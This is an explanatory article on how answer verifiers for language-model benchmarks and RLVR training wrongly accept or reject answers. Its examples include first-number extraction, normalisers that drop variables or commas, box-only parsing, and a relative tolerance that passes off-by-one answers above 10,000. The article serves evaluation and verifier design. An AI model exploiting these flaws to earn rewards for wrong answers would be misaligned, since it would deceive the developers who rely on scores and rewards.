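# Soundness and completeness of answer verifiers: wrong answers that pass and correct answers that fail

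## What an answer verifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

An answer verifier is a program, or a second language model, that decides whether a language model's answer to a problem is correct. It takes the problem, the model's response and usually a stored reference answer to compare the response with, and it returns accept or reject. Developers use these verdicts to score models on benchmarks and to reward them during training. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifier as a function ψ(x, y, y_ref), which equals 1 if the response y is equivalent to the reference answer y_ref given the problem x, and 0 otherwise. In practice, developers usually approximate this ideal with a program that, as *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes it, extracts a piece of text from the response, normalises it and compares it with the reference under some notion of equivalence.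 The program can make a mistake at any of these steps.

Suppose a problem asks for the probability that exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. The reference answer is 1/2. The verifier takes the first number in the response and accepts the response if that number is written exactly as "1/2".

| Response | Is it correct? | First number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is 1/2. | Yes | 1/2 | Accept |
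| The answer is 0.5. | Yes | 0.5 | Reject |
| There can be no heads, one or two, so the answer is 1/3. | No | 1/3 | Reject |
| Each coin shows heads with probability 1/2, so the answer is 1/4. | No | 1/2 | Accept |

The rejection of 0.5 is a false negative, a correct answer that the verifier rejects. The acceptance of 1/4 is a false positive, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Both errors are plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses 1/2 against 0.5 as its opening example of a verifier error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists taking the first number anywhere in the response among the realistic bugs of short verifiers. Comparing the numbers by value would fix the false negative. Reading only what follows "the answer is" would fix the false positive, but the verifier would then miss every response that words its conclusion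 differently.

The coin verifier is rule-based, meaning it uses hand-written rules for extraction, parsing and comparison. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges the response. It is generative if it writes text before its verdict and discriminative if it outputs only the verdict. A task-specific checker is code that tests whether the answer has the property the task asks for, instead of comparing it with a reference answer. For example, it might check that a proposed route visits every city once.

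A model's score on a benchmark is the share of problems on which the verifier accepts its answer, so changing the verifier can change the score even if the model stays the same. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face, which ran a public ranking of open models, replaced the verifier for a set of 1,324 hard mathematics problems and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the list. The new verifier accepted an average of 61 more answers per model, which raised the average score by 4.66 percentage points. The scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually put their answers inside a LaTeX box command that the old verifier could not read.

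In training, the verdict becomes a reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that replaces the learned reward model of earlier reinforcement learning with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. The language model in training, called the policy, writes a group of responses to one problem, and the verifier gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then computes an advantage for each response, A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group), and makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the four coin responses form a group, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1/2, and the advantages are +1,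 −1, −1 and +1. The update therefore pushes the policy towards the response that ends in 1/4 as strongly as towards the one that says 1/2, and away from 0.5 as strongly as from 1/3.

### Soundness and completeness

For a given problem, let C be the set of correct responses and A the set of responses the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if A lies inside C, so that it accepts only correct responses. It is complete if A contains C, so that it accepts every correct response. A verifier with both properties has A = C. The coin verifier has neither, since it accepts the incorrect response ending in 1/4 and rejects the correct response 0.5.

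Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer, gives the same set definitions for program analysis in an article for Communications of the ACM and points out that each property is easy to achieve by itself. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound, because the empty set lies inside any set, and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. His everyday example is a bank that stops all card fraud by refusing all payments. Calling a verifier sound is therefore informative only if we also know how much it rejects.

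Some useful verifiers are sound but not complete. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write programs in Verus, a system that checks mathematically whether a program meets its formal specification. If Verus accepts a program, the program meets the specification on every permitted input, which a handful of unit tests cannot guarantee. But Verus also fails to confirm some correct programs. With this in mind, Wilf and colleagues fine-tune only on accepted programs. A correct program that Verus rejects is then left out of the training data, whereas GRPO could have penalized the model for it.

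Soundness and completeness also have a technical sense in complexity theory, where a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines completeness as requiring that some prover can get every valid claim accepted with high probability. Soundness requires that no prover can get an invalid claim accepted with more than a small probability. Applied to an answer verifier, soundness covers every possible response, including those that a policy may only start to write after a few hundred steps of training, whereas an error rate measured on a sample covers only the responses that some model happened to write.

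### What counts as correct

All of this assumes that someone has decided what belongs in C. If the coin problem had ended with "give your answer as a fraction", the verifier would have been right to reject 0.5. The answer contract is the set of stated rules on which forms of answer count, such as rules on boxing, units, rounding and simplification.

Many disputed verdicts are disputes over the contract. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" against "180 minutes", and 0.5π against 90° in a geometry problem, as examples of correct answers that rule-based verifiers may reject. Few people would object to accepting these answers unless the problem had specified the unit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 12/36 against 1/3, which is less clear because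 many teachers would deduct a mark for the unreduced fraction. Xin counts the rejection of an unreduced fraction as a false negative when testing verifiers, but calls unreduced fractions "mathematical non-equivalences" when discussing other people's results.

To keep such cases from distorting the error counts, Xin records which answer forms each verifier's makers say it can handle. Xin does not penalize a verifier for rejecting a boxed answer if its makers never said it could read one, and counts differences over boxes, units and surrounding text as ambiguity in the specification. Xin concedes that these assignments are judgement calls and publishes them so that others can contest them.

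The contract matters just as much for false positives. Ray ran the open-source verifier Math-Verify on ten responses that mention the right value somewhere in the prose without marking it as the final answer, and it accepted all ten. These are false positives under Ray's contract, which requires a marked final answer, but they would be correct acceptances under a contract that requires only that the right value appear. Ray therefore describes the result as a mismatch between two sets of accepted forms.

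Some problems have many right answers, so the reference answer is only one member of C. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, includes tasks that ask for a construction. Its human reviewers have to check that each verifier tests for a whole class of valid objects, not just the stored one.

The designer must also decide whether the reasoning counts. If it does, a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi note. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports on 105 answers to science questions that a verification system had certified. In 25 of them, the final answer matched the key but a language model auditor rejected the reasoning. Those 25 are correct acceptances if only the final value counts, and false positives if the reasoning counts and the auditor was right. It is far from certain that the auditor was right, because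 it was not given the complete intermediate states of the reasoning, and no human or formal proof checker confirmed its verdicts.

Meyer argues in Communications of the ACM that soundness and completeness have no meaning until someone has decided which cases are desirable. In his example, a tool wrongly reports that a piece of code can never run. If the tool warns programmers about bad style, this is a false alarm, and the tool is incomplete. If the tool is a compiler that deletes unused code, the same mistake makes it unsound, because it will delete code that the program needs.

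### Error rates on 1,000 responses

Real verifiers are rarely perfectly sound or complete, so their error rates matter in practice. Suppose a policy generates 1,000 responses, 600 of them correct, and the verifier rejects 84 of the correct ones and accepts 4 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 516 | 84 | 600 |
| Wrong | 4 | 396 | 400 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

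The 84 false negatives give three different percentages, according to what one divides by, and the 4 false positives give two more figures.

| Figure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate: share of correct answers that the verifier rejects | 84 / 600 | 14% |
| False negatives as a share of all responses | 84 / 1,000 | 8.4% |
| False negatives as a share of rejected responses | 84 / 480 | 17.5% |
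| False-positive rate: share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 4 / 400 | 1% |
| Precision: share of accepted answers that are correct | 516 / 520 | 99.2% |
| Recall: share of correct answers that the verifier accepts | 516 / 600 | 86% |

Recall is 100% minus the false-negative rate. A complete verifier has a recall of 100%, and a sound verifier has a false-positive rate of 0. The counts in this example are invented, but the recall equals the average that Huang and colleagues found for common rule-based verifiers, whose precision also exceeded 99%. On a benchmark, a policy that deserves a score of 60% would get 52% from this verifier.

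Cai and colleagues write the false-positive rate as ρ₀ = P(accept | wrong) and the false-negative rate as ρ₁ = P(reject | correct). A correct response then receives an average reward of 1 − ρ₁, here 0.86, and a wrong one receives ρ₀, here 0.01. The difference, 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ = 0.85, is known as Youden's index and measures how well the verifier distinguishes correct responses from wrong ones. Soundness or completeness alone is worthless, since the index is 0 for a verifier that rejects everything (ρ₀ = 0, ρ₁ = 1) and for one that accepts everything (ρ₀ = 1, ρ₁ = 0).

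The two error rates take the truth as given and ask what the verifier does. Precision and the share of rejections that are mistaken go the other way, and so they depend on how good the policy is. Keep ρ₀ at 1% and ρ₁ at 14%, and vary only the number of correct responses:

| Correct responses in 1,000 | Rejected responses that are correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 of 905 (1.5%) | 86 of 95 (90.5%) |
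| 600 | 84 of 480 (17.5%) | 516 of 520 (99.2%) |
| 900 | 126 of 225 (56%) | 774 of 775 (99.9%) |

With a strong enough policy, most of what this verifier rejects is correct, although the verifier itself has not changed at all.

Published figures use all of these denominators, sometimes under the same name. Xu and colleagues collected 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected and judged 87,000 of them, 38.5%, to be correct. That figure corresponds to the 17.5% in the example. Their abstract, however, describes it as 38% of "model-generated responses", which would correspond to the 8.4%. Cai and colleagues describe it correctly in their main text, but a figure caption in their paper presents it as a false-negative rate, which would correspond to the 14%. The actual false-negative rate could be much lower than 38.5%. Xu and colleagues generated about a million responses, four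 to each of some 250,000 problems. If nearly all the responses outside the rejected set were correct and accepted, the false-negative rate would be about 10%.

The term "precision" is also ambiguous. Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, prefers to define it as the share of rejections that are justified, because an analysis tool exists to catch faults and a rejection is its positive finding. By that definition, the verifier in the example has a precision of 396/480, or 82.5%, and the 99.2% measures its soundness.

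A verifier can also get a misleadingly low error rate by failing to return verdicts. If it crashes on every wrong answer, it accepts none of them, so a careless count gives it a false-positive rate of 0. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs on which the verifier returns any verdict, alongside the error rates. Ray does the same and also gives the counts. For Math-Verify, it reports 10 false positives among 60 wrong responses, no false negatives among 40 correct ones, and a coverage of 90 out of 100.

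## Finding and parsing the answer in a response

Rule-based verifiers differ in how they extract, normalise and compare answers. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* searches the response for an answer, converts it into an expression in SymPy (a Python library for symbolic mathematics), and compares that expression with the reference. Simpler verifiers follow the same steps but compare text instead of expressions.

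### Locating the answer

Suppose a problem asks for the larger root of x² − 7x + 12 = 0, which is 4. The table applies four simple extraction rules to six responses.

| Response | Correct? | First number | Last number | Last box | Last "Answer:" line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The roots are 3 and 4, so the larger is 4. | Yes | 3, reject | 4, accept | None, reject | None, reject |
| 4 is a root, but the larger one is `\boxed{5}`. | No | 4, accept | 5, reject | 5, reject | None, reject |
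| The larger root is `\boxed{4}`. Check: 16 − 28 + 12 = 0. | Yes | 4, accept | 0, reject | 4, accept | None, reject |
| The larger root is `\boxed{4}` and the smaller is `\boxed{3}`. | Yes | 4, accept | 3, reject | 3, reject | None, reject |
| Answer: 5 (new line) Answer: 4 | Yes, if the last answer counts | 5, reject | 4, accept | None, reject | 4, accept |
| The roots multiply to 12 and add up to 7, so try 3 and (cut off after) 4 | No final answer | 12, reject | 4, accept | None, reject | None, reject |

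The first-number rule accepts the wrong second response, as it did in the coin example. In Ray's tests, a verifier with this rule accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses, and requiring a marked final answer cut that to 28. But the box rule rejects the first response only because it lacks a box.

The open-source training library verl has a simple matcher for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Two other training libraries, Oumi and XTuner, contain versions of it. The matcher has a strict mode, which looks for four hash signs followed by a number, and a flexible mode, which takes the last number it finds. XTuner searches only the last 300 characters of the response because the answer usually comes at the end.

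Even the strict mode mishandles some answers. In Oumi's copy, the search pattern allows only a minus sign, digits, full stops and commas, so "#### $18" never matches, even though the code later deletes dollar signs from the extracted number. "#### 1/2" does match, but the pattern stops at the slash and returns 1. That does no harm on GSM8K, where fractions are not expected, but it would on a harder set of problems.

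Under the reward scheme documented in verl's *gsm8k example.rst*, a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect answer earns 0.1, and a response in which the matcher finds no answer earns 0. A correct response without the hash signs therefore earns less than a wrong response with them. Strict extraction also affects evaluation. According to a note in verl's *Algorithm Baselines*, more flexible extraction might give higher scores.

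Math-Verify tries many patterns, from the most specific way of presenting an answer to the loosest. If a pattern matches in several places, it starts with the last match. It returns the first match it tries that converts to SymPy. This lets it find 14 + 7√2 in a sentence that simply states the perimeter of a triangle. Hugging Face gives this as an example of an answer the old leaderboard missed, because the old verifier required the exact wording "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct."

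If Math-Verify cannot parse the final answer, it keeps searching and may return an intermediate result instead. Searching for multiple-choice letters causes a similar problem. Hugging Face advises against combining this search with the other patterns because it will often pick up a stray A, B, C or D from the text.

A verifier that reads only one box can miss part of an answer split across several. The strict-box mode in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) searches the final 100 characters of a response for the last `\boxed{` and reads up to the matching brace. If a response puts two roots in separate boxes, the verifier extracts only the second. It also finds no answer when more than 100 characters of explanation follow the box.

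Contradictory answers are harder to parse, because an answer's position isn't enough to determine whether it is the response's final answer. If the correct answer is 4, a response that gives 5, corrects the mistake and ends with 4 should probably pass, while one that offers 5 and 4 as alternatives probably should not. A last-match rule accepts both. Ray tested a check that rejects inconsistent final answers, and it removed none of the 28 false positives that remained after the marker requirement, so this error may be uncommon, at least on those test cases.

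A response is truncated when it reaches the maximum length before the model has finished. Rules that need a marker will usually reject such a response, while the last-number rule takes the last number before the cut as the answer. NVIDIA's box extractor returns nothing if the text breaks off inside a second box, even if the first box was complete. Rejection is the obvious verdict for an unfinished response, though it also penalizes reasoning that was on the right track. Gupta and Joshi cite work that treats this penalty as noise in the reward. They also report that leaving truncated responses out of the update helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

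### Normalising and parsing

After extracting the text, the verifier has to handle the many ways of writing the same answer. A string normaliser is meant to turn equivalent answers into identical strings by deleting and replacing characters. NVIDIA's verifier, adapted from one in verl, is an example short enough to work through by hand. In its default mode, it takes the text after the last "Answer:" in the final 300 characters of the response, normalises that text and the reference, and accepts the response if they match exactly.

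| Input | Normalised string | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `5.` | `5.` | Rejected against 5 |
| `1,000` | `1000` | Accepted against 1000 |
| `1,23` | `123` | Accepted against `12,3` |
| `3 minutes` | `3` | Accepted against `3 hours` |
| `3 kilometers` | `3kilo` | Rejected against `3 km` |
| `50%` | `50%` | Rejected against 50 |
| `\frac12` | `\frac{1}{2}` | Accepted against `\frac{1}{2}` |
| `2\cdot\sqrt{2}` | `2\cdot\sqrt{2}` | Rejected against `2\sqrt{2}` |
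| `2a + b` | `2+b` | Accepted against `2 + b` |
| `x + y = 0` | `0` | Accepted against `2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0` |

Several of these rules work for the answers their programmers had in mind but damage others. Keeping only what follows the equals sign turns "x = 5" into 5, but it also reduces every equation with zero on the right to 0. The rule that deletes the English article "a" also deletes the variable a if a space follows it. The list of words to remove includes "sue" and "childrentickets", which presumably come from particular test problems.

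Commas are ambiguous. The normaliser removes them whenever the rest of the string consists of digits, so "1,23" (the roots 1 and 23) and "12,3" (the roots 12 and 3) both become "123". It leaves "(1,23)" unchanged because of the brackets. Requiring three digits after each comma would help, but "1,234" could still be either a number or a list of two numbers.

Wrong answers that pass these rules are easy to construct but not necessarily common. Huang and colleagues found high precision for a verifier from verl, among others, but they measured it on responses from a single strong model. Recall fell as low as 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of problems.

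Math-Verify also cleans up the text, but then parses it with a grammar to build a mathematical expression. In Hugging Face's examples, `frac13` becomes 1/3, `x = 1` becomes 1, `10 cm` becomes 10 and `10%` becomes 0.1. Unlike the string normaliser, it keeps 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as an equation. It also reads `7\sqrt{2}` as 7 times √2, so it doesn't matter whether the response includes a multiplication sign.

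A grammar cannot settle every case. `3\frac{1}{2}` means three times a half, or 1.5, under the rule for implicit multiplication, but most people would read it as three and a half. Converting 10% to 0.1 is right if the reference is a proportion, but if the reference is the percentage 10, the comparison step has to account for the factor of 100. Dropping the unit from 10 cm lets it match a reference of 10, but the verifier can then no longer detect a wrong unit.

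A trailing full stop can also make Math-Verify reject a correct answer. Xin found that it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Xin attributes such failures to normalisation, but according to the documentation, the normaliser already fixes stray spaces and dots, so the failures might occur earlier, during extraction.

How much the parser should repair depends on whether its output is used for evaluation or training. For training rewards, Hugging Face recommends switching off the repair of malformed fractions and roots, so that the model has to write valid LaTeX. An answer such as `\frac13`, which TeX displays correctly, could then count as correct in an evaluation and wrong in training. Both settings are legitimate because they place different requirements on how an answer is written.

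The configuration also includes the software version. Math-Verify supports three versions of ANTLR4, the software that runs its grammar, and Hugging Face advises users to specify one. Xin reports that behaviour differs between them, but gives no example. Math-Verify itself has also changed quickly. The *math-verify* page on piwheels, a package index, lists 17 releases between January 2025 and January 2026, 15 of them in the first six weeks. Two papers that say they used Math-Verify may therefore have used different parsers.

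### How much of a score depends on these stages

Gupta and Joshi credit the 2024 Tulu 3 work with an early finding that the choice of extraction method alone could shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a blog post from May 2026, reports a swing of almost 80 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the benchmark.

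The post tests two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It calls them base models because its own training method starts from them, but they had already been trained to reason at length and put the final answer in a box. The prompt specifies a last line of the form "Answer: ...", but the models often wrote only the box. The post scores each model's 4,000 responses, eight per problem, under each of three policies.

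| Policy | Extraction | Comparison | Qwen3-8B score | Qwen3-14B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Answer:" line | Normalised strings | 18.55% | 35.05% |
| B | "Answer:" line, or a box if there is none | Normalised strings | 78.15% | 71.73% |
| C | Math-Verify | Symbolic equivalence | 96.35% | 94.53% |

For the 8B model, the total difference is 77.80 points. Adding the box accounts for 59.60 points (77%), and the step to symbolic equivalence accounts for 18.20 (23%). For the 14B model, the total is 59.48 points, and the shares are 62% and 38%. Extraction is therefore the larger factor in both models, although the post claims at one point that equivalence "dominates on Qwen3 outputs". On AIME, a competition with whole-number answers, the step to equivalence adds only 1 to 3 points, while the box adds more than 60.

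These shares are rough. Moving from B to C replaces the extractor as well as the comparison, so some of the 18.20 points could come from better extraction. Introducing symbolic comparison before the box might also change the shares. The post also assumes that the extra acceptances are all correct answers. One of its examples is x² − 2x + 1 against a reference of (x − 1)², but that answer would be wrong if the problem had asked for the factored form.

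Policy A also enforces the prompt's requirements for the answer, so its rejections are not clearly errors. But 18.55% is a very misleading measure of the model's mathematical ability.

The loss from extraction depends on the model and how it is run. *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports an earlier experiment by the same group, Sang, Xu and colleagues, who ran Qwen3 models without their long-reasoning mode. The "Answer:" rule missed correct boxed answers in 18.1% of samples from the 4B model, 9.5% from the 8B model and 2.7% from the 32B model. Yet switching from the box format to the "Answer:" format lowered MATH-500 scores by 20 to 42 points. Sang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar instruction also made the models reason worse. That is plausible, but the two formats also used different comparison functions, so some of the remaining loss could come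 from the verifier.

Even if the verifier stays the same throughout training, its scores can be misleading when training changes how the model writes. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* describes this effect in a method that teaches models to give shorter responses. After 100 steps, the 8B model used simpler notation and more often wrote an "Answer:" line without a box. Its score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under policy A but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under policy C.

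Part of the decline comes from answers that Math-Verify failed to extract. Outside LaTeX, its default patterns match numbers and arithmetic, so it missed lines such as "Answer: north". The post adds a second pass that puts the text after "Answer:" into a box and runs Math-Verify again, accepting the response if either pass succeeds. This recovers 3.23 points for the trained 8B model and 5.47 for the 14B model, whose apparent loss from training becomes a small gain.

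The second pass can also accept a response that gives two different answers. If a response puts 4 in a box and then writes "Answer: 5", it can pass whether the reference is 4 or 5. The post doesn't report how many wrong answers were accepted this way, so the effect on soundness is unknown.

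## Deciding whether two answers are equal

After parsing a response, a rule-based verifier must decide whether the result equals the reference answer. It usually runs a cascade of tests, starting with the one that takes the least computation, and stops as soon as the answers pass one. Xin tested a typical three-step cascade, which checks whether the two strings are identical, then whether the two numbers agree to within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and finally whether SymPy can simplify the difference between the two expressions to zero.

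### The comparison cascade

Suppose that the reference answer to a geometry problem is √(4a² + 3b²)/(2√3) and a response gives √(12a² + 9b²)/6. The cascade compares them as follows:

1. The strings differ, and no amount of deleting spaces or tidying up fractions will make them identical.
2. Neither expression converts to a number, because both contain the letters a and b, so the numeric step does not apply.
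3. The program subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the result. Since 12a² + 9b² = 3(4a² + 3b²), the response equals √3·√(4a² + 3b²)/6. Multiplying the top and bottom of the reference by √3 gives the same expression, so the difference is 0 and the verifier should accept.

The third step succeeds only if the simplifier takes the factor of 3 out of the root or reduces the expression to zero in some other way. If it leaves the root unchanged, two terms remain and the verifier rejects a correct answer. Setting a = b = 1 gives about 0.7638 for both expressions, which suggests that they are equal but does not prove it.

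Real cascades vary. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Math-Verify also checks early whether two expressions have the same structure, so a + b matches b + a without simplification. cobi-inc's *math grader* has no numeric tolerance. It accepts a response if the normalised strings match or if SymPy simplifies the difference to 0, and it requires whole numbers to match exactly.

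Even the string step can accept a wrong answer. VLMEvalKit is a toolkit for evaluating models that process images, and a copy of its *math_utils/grader.py* deletes all spaces before one of its string comparisons. This turns "1 1/2" into "11/2", so one and a half matches five and a half. The numeric step has an option for percentages that also accepts the reference divided or multiplied by 100. With this option on, a reference of 5 matches 0.05 and 500, even if the question asked for a count.

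The cascade accepts an answer as soon as any step does, so adding a step can recover correct answers that earlier steps missed, but it cannot reject a wrong answer that an earlier step accepted. VLMEvalKit follows this pattern except that it rejects a response without trying the symbolic step if both answers are numbers and they don't match.

### Why no program can settle every pair

A better simplifier would recognise more equal pairs, but no simplifier can recognise all of them. Daniel Richardson proved a result of this kind in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968). Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, states it for expressions built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and a variable x, using addition, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every such expression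 E, whether E = 0.

The proof connects this question to equations in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial p with integer coefficients, whether p = 0 has a solution in integers. *Undecidable problems* (2012) sketches a modern version of the argument, which turns p into the function

L = −2 + 4p² + G·(sin² πx₁ + … + sin² πxₙ),

where G is a positive polynomial that grows very quickly. At integer points all the sines are 0. If such a point solves p = 0, then L = −2 there. If it doesn't, p² is at least 1 and L is at least 2. Between the integers, the G term is large enough to keep L above 1 whenever p = 0 has no integer solution. Deciding whether L ever falls below zero would therefore decide whether p = 0 has an integer solution, which no algorithm can do in general.

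Taking the absolute value turns this into a question about equality. The functions |L| and L are equal exactly when L is never negative, so no program can decide for every L whether |L| = L. *Undecidable problems* notes that automatic homework graders face this kind of question when they check whether two expressions define the same function.

Whether equality can be decided depends on which functions the expressions may contain. According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965--1975* (2025), a history of computer algebra, determining whether E < 0 is undecidable for expressions with ln 2, π, the exponential and the sine, but to prove the same for E = 0 Richardson also needed the absolute value, whose inclusion was somewhat controversial at the time. Equality of polynomials, by contrast, is easy to decide by expanding both sides and comparing coefficients. Some cases in between are open.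 *Undecidable problems* gives the example of deciding for which rational numbers r, s and t the equation e^(e^r) + e^s + t = 0 holds. An algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement about exponentials, is true.

Most answers to benchmark problems are numbers, fractions, roots or polynomials, so they lie outside the undecidable class. When a verifier fails on these, the simplifier is to blame. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests*, part of the documentation for an online system that marks students' mathematics, gives an example from Cardano's 16th-century algebra book:

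∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10)

The expression ∛(6√3 + 10) − ∛(6√3 − 10) equals 2, because the first cube root is √3 + 1 and the second is √3 − 1. STACK's algebraic test cannot establish this equality, because the general simplifier it relies on doesn't find the necessary steps. An algorithm for numbers of this kind exists.

A simplifier can also take too long. According to STACK, expanding a power such as (x − a)¹⁰⁰ or factoring x¹⁰⁵ − 1 can cause trouble. Teachers can switch off factoring, which weakens the test but avoids timeouts. Time limits vary widely. Xin allowed five seconds per comparison. Mintlify's *math rubric*, a documentation page for a library of training environments, suggests 2 seconds for fast evaluation and 30 for complex symbolic mathematics. A wrapper around Math-Verify, in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, defaults to 30 seconds.

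The verifier still has to return a reward when the time runs out. If it treats a timeout as a rejection, a correct answer in a complicated form gets 0, though the same answer might get 1 with a longer limit or on a less busy machine. The grader in inclusionAI's training library AReaL returns False if no step confirms the equality, so it gives the same verdict when the answers are unequal and when it cannot determine whether they are equal. Wolfram's equality test distinguishes these cases because it can return True, return False, or leave the equation unevaluated.

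### Simplification and random points

If every rewriting step is valid, simplification never changes the value of an expression. Reducing the difference between two answers to 0 therefore proves that they are equal, and a verifier that accepts only on this basis never treats unequal answers as equal. Failing to reach 0 does not prove that the answers differ, since other valid steps might have reached it.

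Evaluating both expressions at randomly chosen points has the opposite weakness. Equal polynomials have the same value at every point, so with exact arithmetic the test never rejects a response that equals the reference, but it can accept one that doesn't. If the reference is x² and the response is 3x − 2, their difference is (x − 1)(x − 2), so they agree at x = 1 and x = 2. A verifier that tests one whole number picked at random from 1 to 10 will accept this wrong answer 20% of the time.

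The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits this risk for polynomials in any number of variables. Let D be the difference between the two polynomials, and suppose it is not identically zero and has total degree d. Choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers. Then

P(D = 0 at the chosen point) ≤ d/|S|.

With one variable, this follows because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With more variables, we remove them one at a time. We write D as a polynomial in x₁ whose coefficients are polynomials in the remaining variables, and let k be the highest power of x₁ that appears. The coefficient of x₁ᵏ has degree at most d − k, so by the same argument with one variable fewer, it vanishes with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it does not vanish, a polynomial of degree k in x₁ remains, and a random x₁ is a root with probability at most k/|S|. D therefore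 vanishes with probability at most (d − k)/|S| + k/|S| = d/|S|.

In the example with x² and 3x − 2, d is 2 and S has 10 members, so the bound equals the 20% found above. Choosing from 1,000 numbers reduces the bound to 0.2%. For a difference of degree 10 and a set of a million numbers, one test accepts a false equality with probability at most 1 in 100,000, and two independent tests both do so with probability at most 1 in 10 billion.

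The lemma also works for the geometry answers if the verifier compares their squares. Both expressions are non-negative for real a and b, so they are equal exactly when their squares are. Multiplying either square by 36 gives 12a² + 9b². If a response instead had √(12a² + 3b²)/6, because the model multiplied only the first term under the root by 3, the difference between the squares, multiplied by 36, would be 6b², which is 0 only when b = 0. A verifier that picks a and b at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99 would accept this wrong answer 1% of the time, within the lemma's bound of 2%.

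The bound applies only to polynomials. The function sin(πx) is 0 at every whole number, so a verifier that tests only whole numbers will always accept it as equal to 0. Similarly, |x| and x agree at every positive number, so a verifier that tests only positive numbers will always accept them as equal.

Floating-point arithmetic weakens the other guarantee, that the test never rejects a true equality. The expressions x and (x + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ are equal, but at x = 1 standard double-precision arithmetic gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, because it cannot represent 10¹⁶ + 1. Verifiers that use floating-point numbers therefore need a tolerance, which lets some false equalities pass.

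Isaac Physics' *Marking Maths, Part 2* describes how one developer combined simplification with tests at random points. When SymPy returned "unequal" for two expressions, the developer couldn't tell whether they really differed or SymPy had failed to simplify them. The developer therefore added code that evaluates both expressions at random points and flags the pair for human review if their values agree within a very small numerical error. Nobody reviews individual verdicts during RLVR, so the designer has to decide in advance whether such a match earns the reward.

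Approximation can prove that two exact numbers without variables differ, and Wolfram uses it for this purpose. If the computed values differ by more than the possible error in computing them, the numbers cannot be equal. Approximation alone never proves equality, because the next digit might differ however many digits agree. A verifier could accept when the difference between the two answers simplifies to 0 and reject when approximation shows that they differ. It would then have to guess only on pairs that neither method settles.

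### Why a relative tolerance accepts off-by-one errors

The numeric step of the cascade is unsound by design, because it accepts numbers that are close but unequal. Python's function for this, `isclose`, accepts a response x against a reference N under relative tolerance r if

|x − N| ≤ r · max(|x|, |N|).

Suppose the reference is a positive whole number N and the response is N − 1. The left side is 1 and the larger number is N, so the verifier accepts if 1 ≤ rN, which means N ≥ 1/r. It accepts N + 1 if N ≥ 1/r − 1. With r = 10⁻⁴, an answer that is off by one therefore passes when the reference is about 10,000 or larger.

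Xin found this threshold when testing the three-step cascade on 1,287 answers that were off by one.

| Size of the reference answer | Cases | Off-by-one answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 20 | 0% |
| 10 to 99 | 134 | 0% |
| 100 to 999 | 560 | 0% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 367 | 0% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 131 | 100% |
| 100,000 or more | 75 | 100% |

Overall, the cascade accepted 206 of the 1,287 off-by-one answers, or 16.0%. That figure is the share of reference answers in the sample that were 10,000 or larger, so it would change with the problems. It would be 0 on AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, and could be close to 100% on counting problems with large answers. The other three verifiers in Xin's test rejected every off-by-one answer.

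Being off by one is also a natural mistake. A set of 20 elements has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty subsets. A model that mistakenly counts the empty set answers 1,048,576, and the cascade accepts it. The cascade accepts 208 wrong whole numbers for this problem, 104 on each side of the correct answer.

inclusionAI's grader and a copy of DeepSeek-Coder's grader hosted by Imperial College London use the same tolerance of 10⁻⁴. A comment in inclusionAI's code includes a warning that relative tolerance has a "significant impact" on results for GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The comment also contains a disabled rule that, when the reference is a whole number, rounds the response to a whole number and then allows only a tiny absolute difference. With a reference of 1,048,575, this rule would reject 1,048,576 but accept 1,048,575.4.

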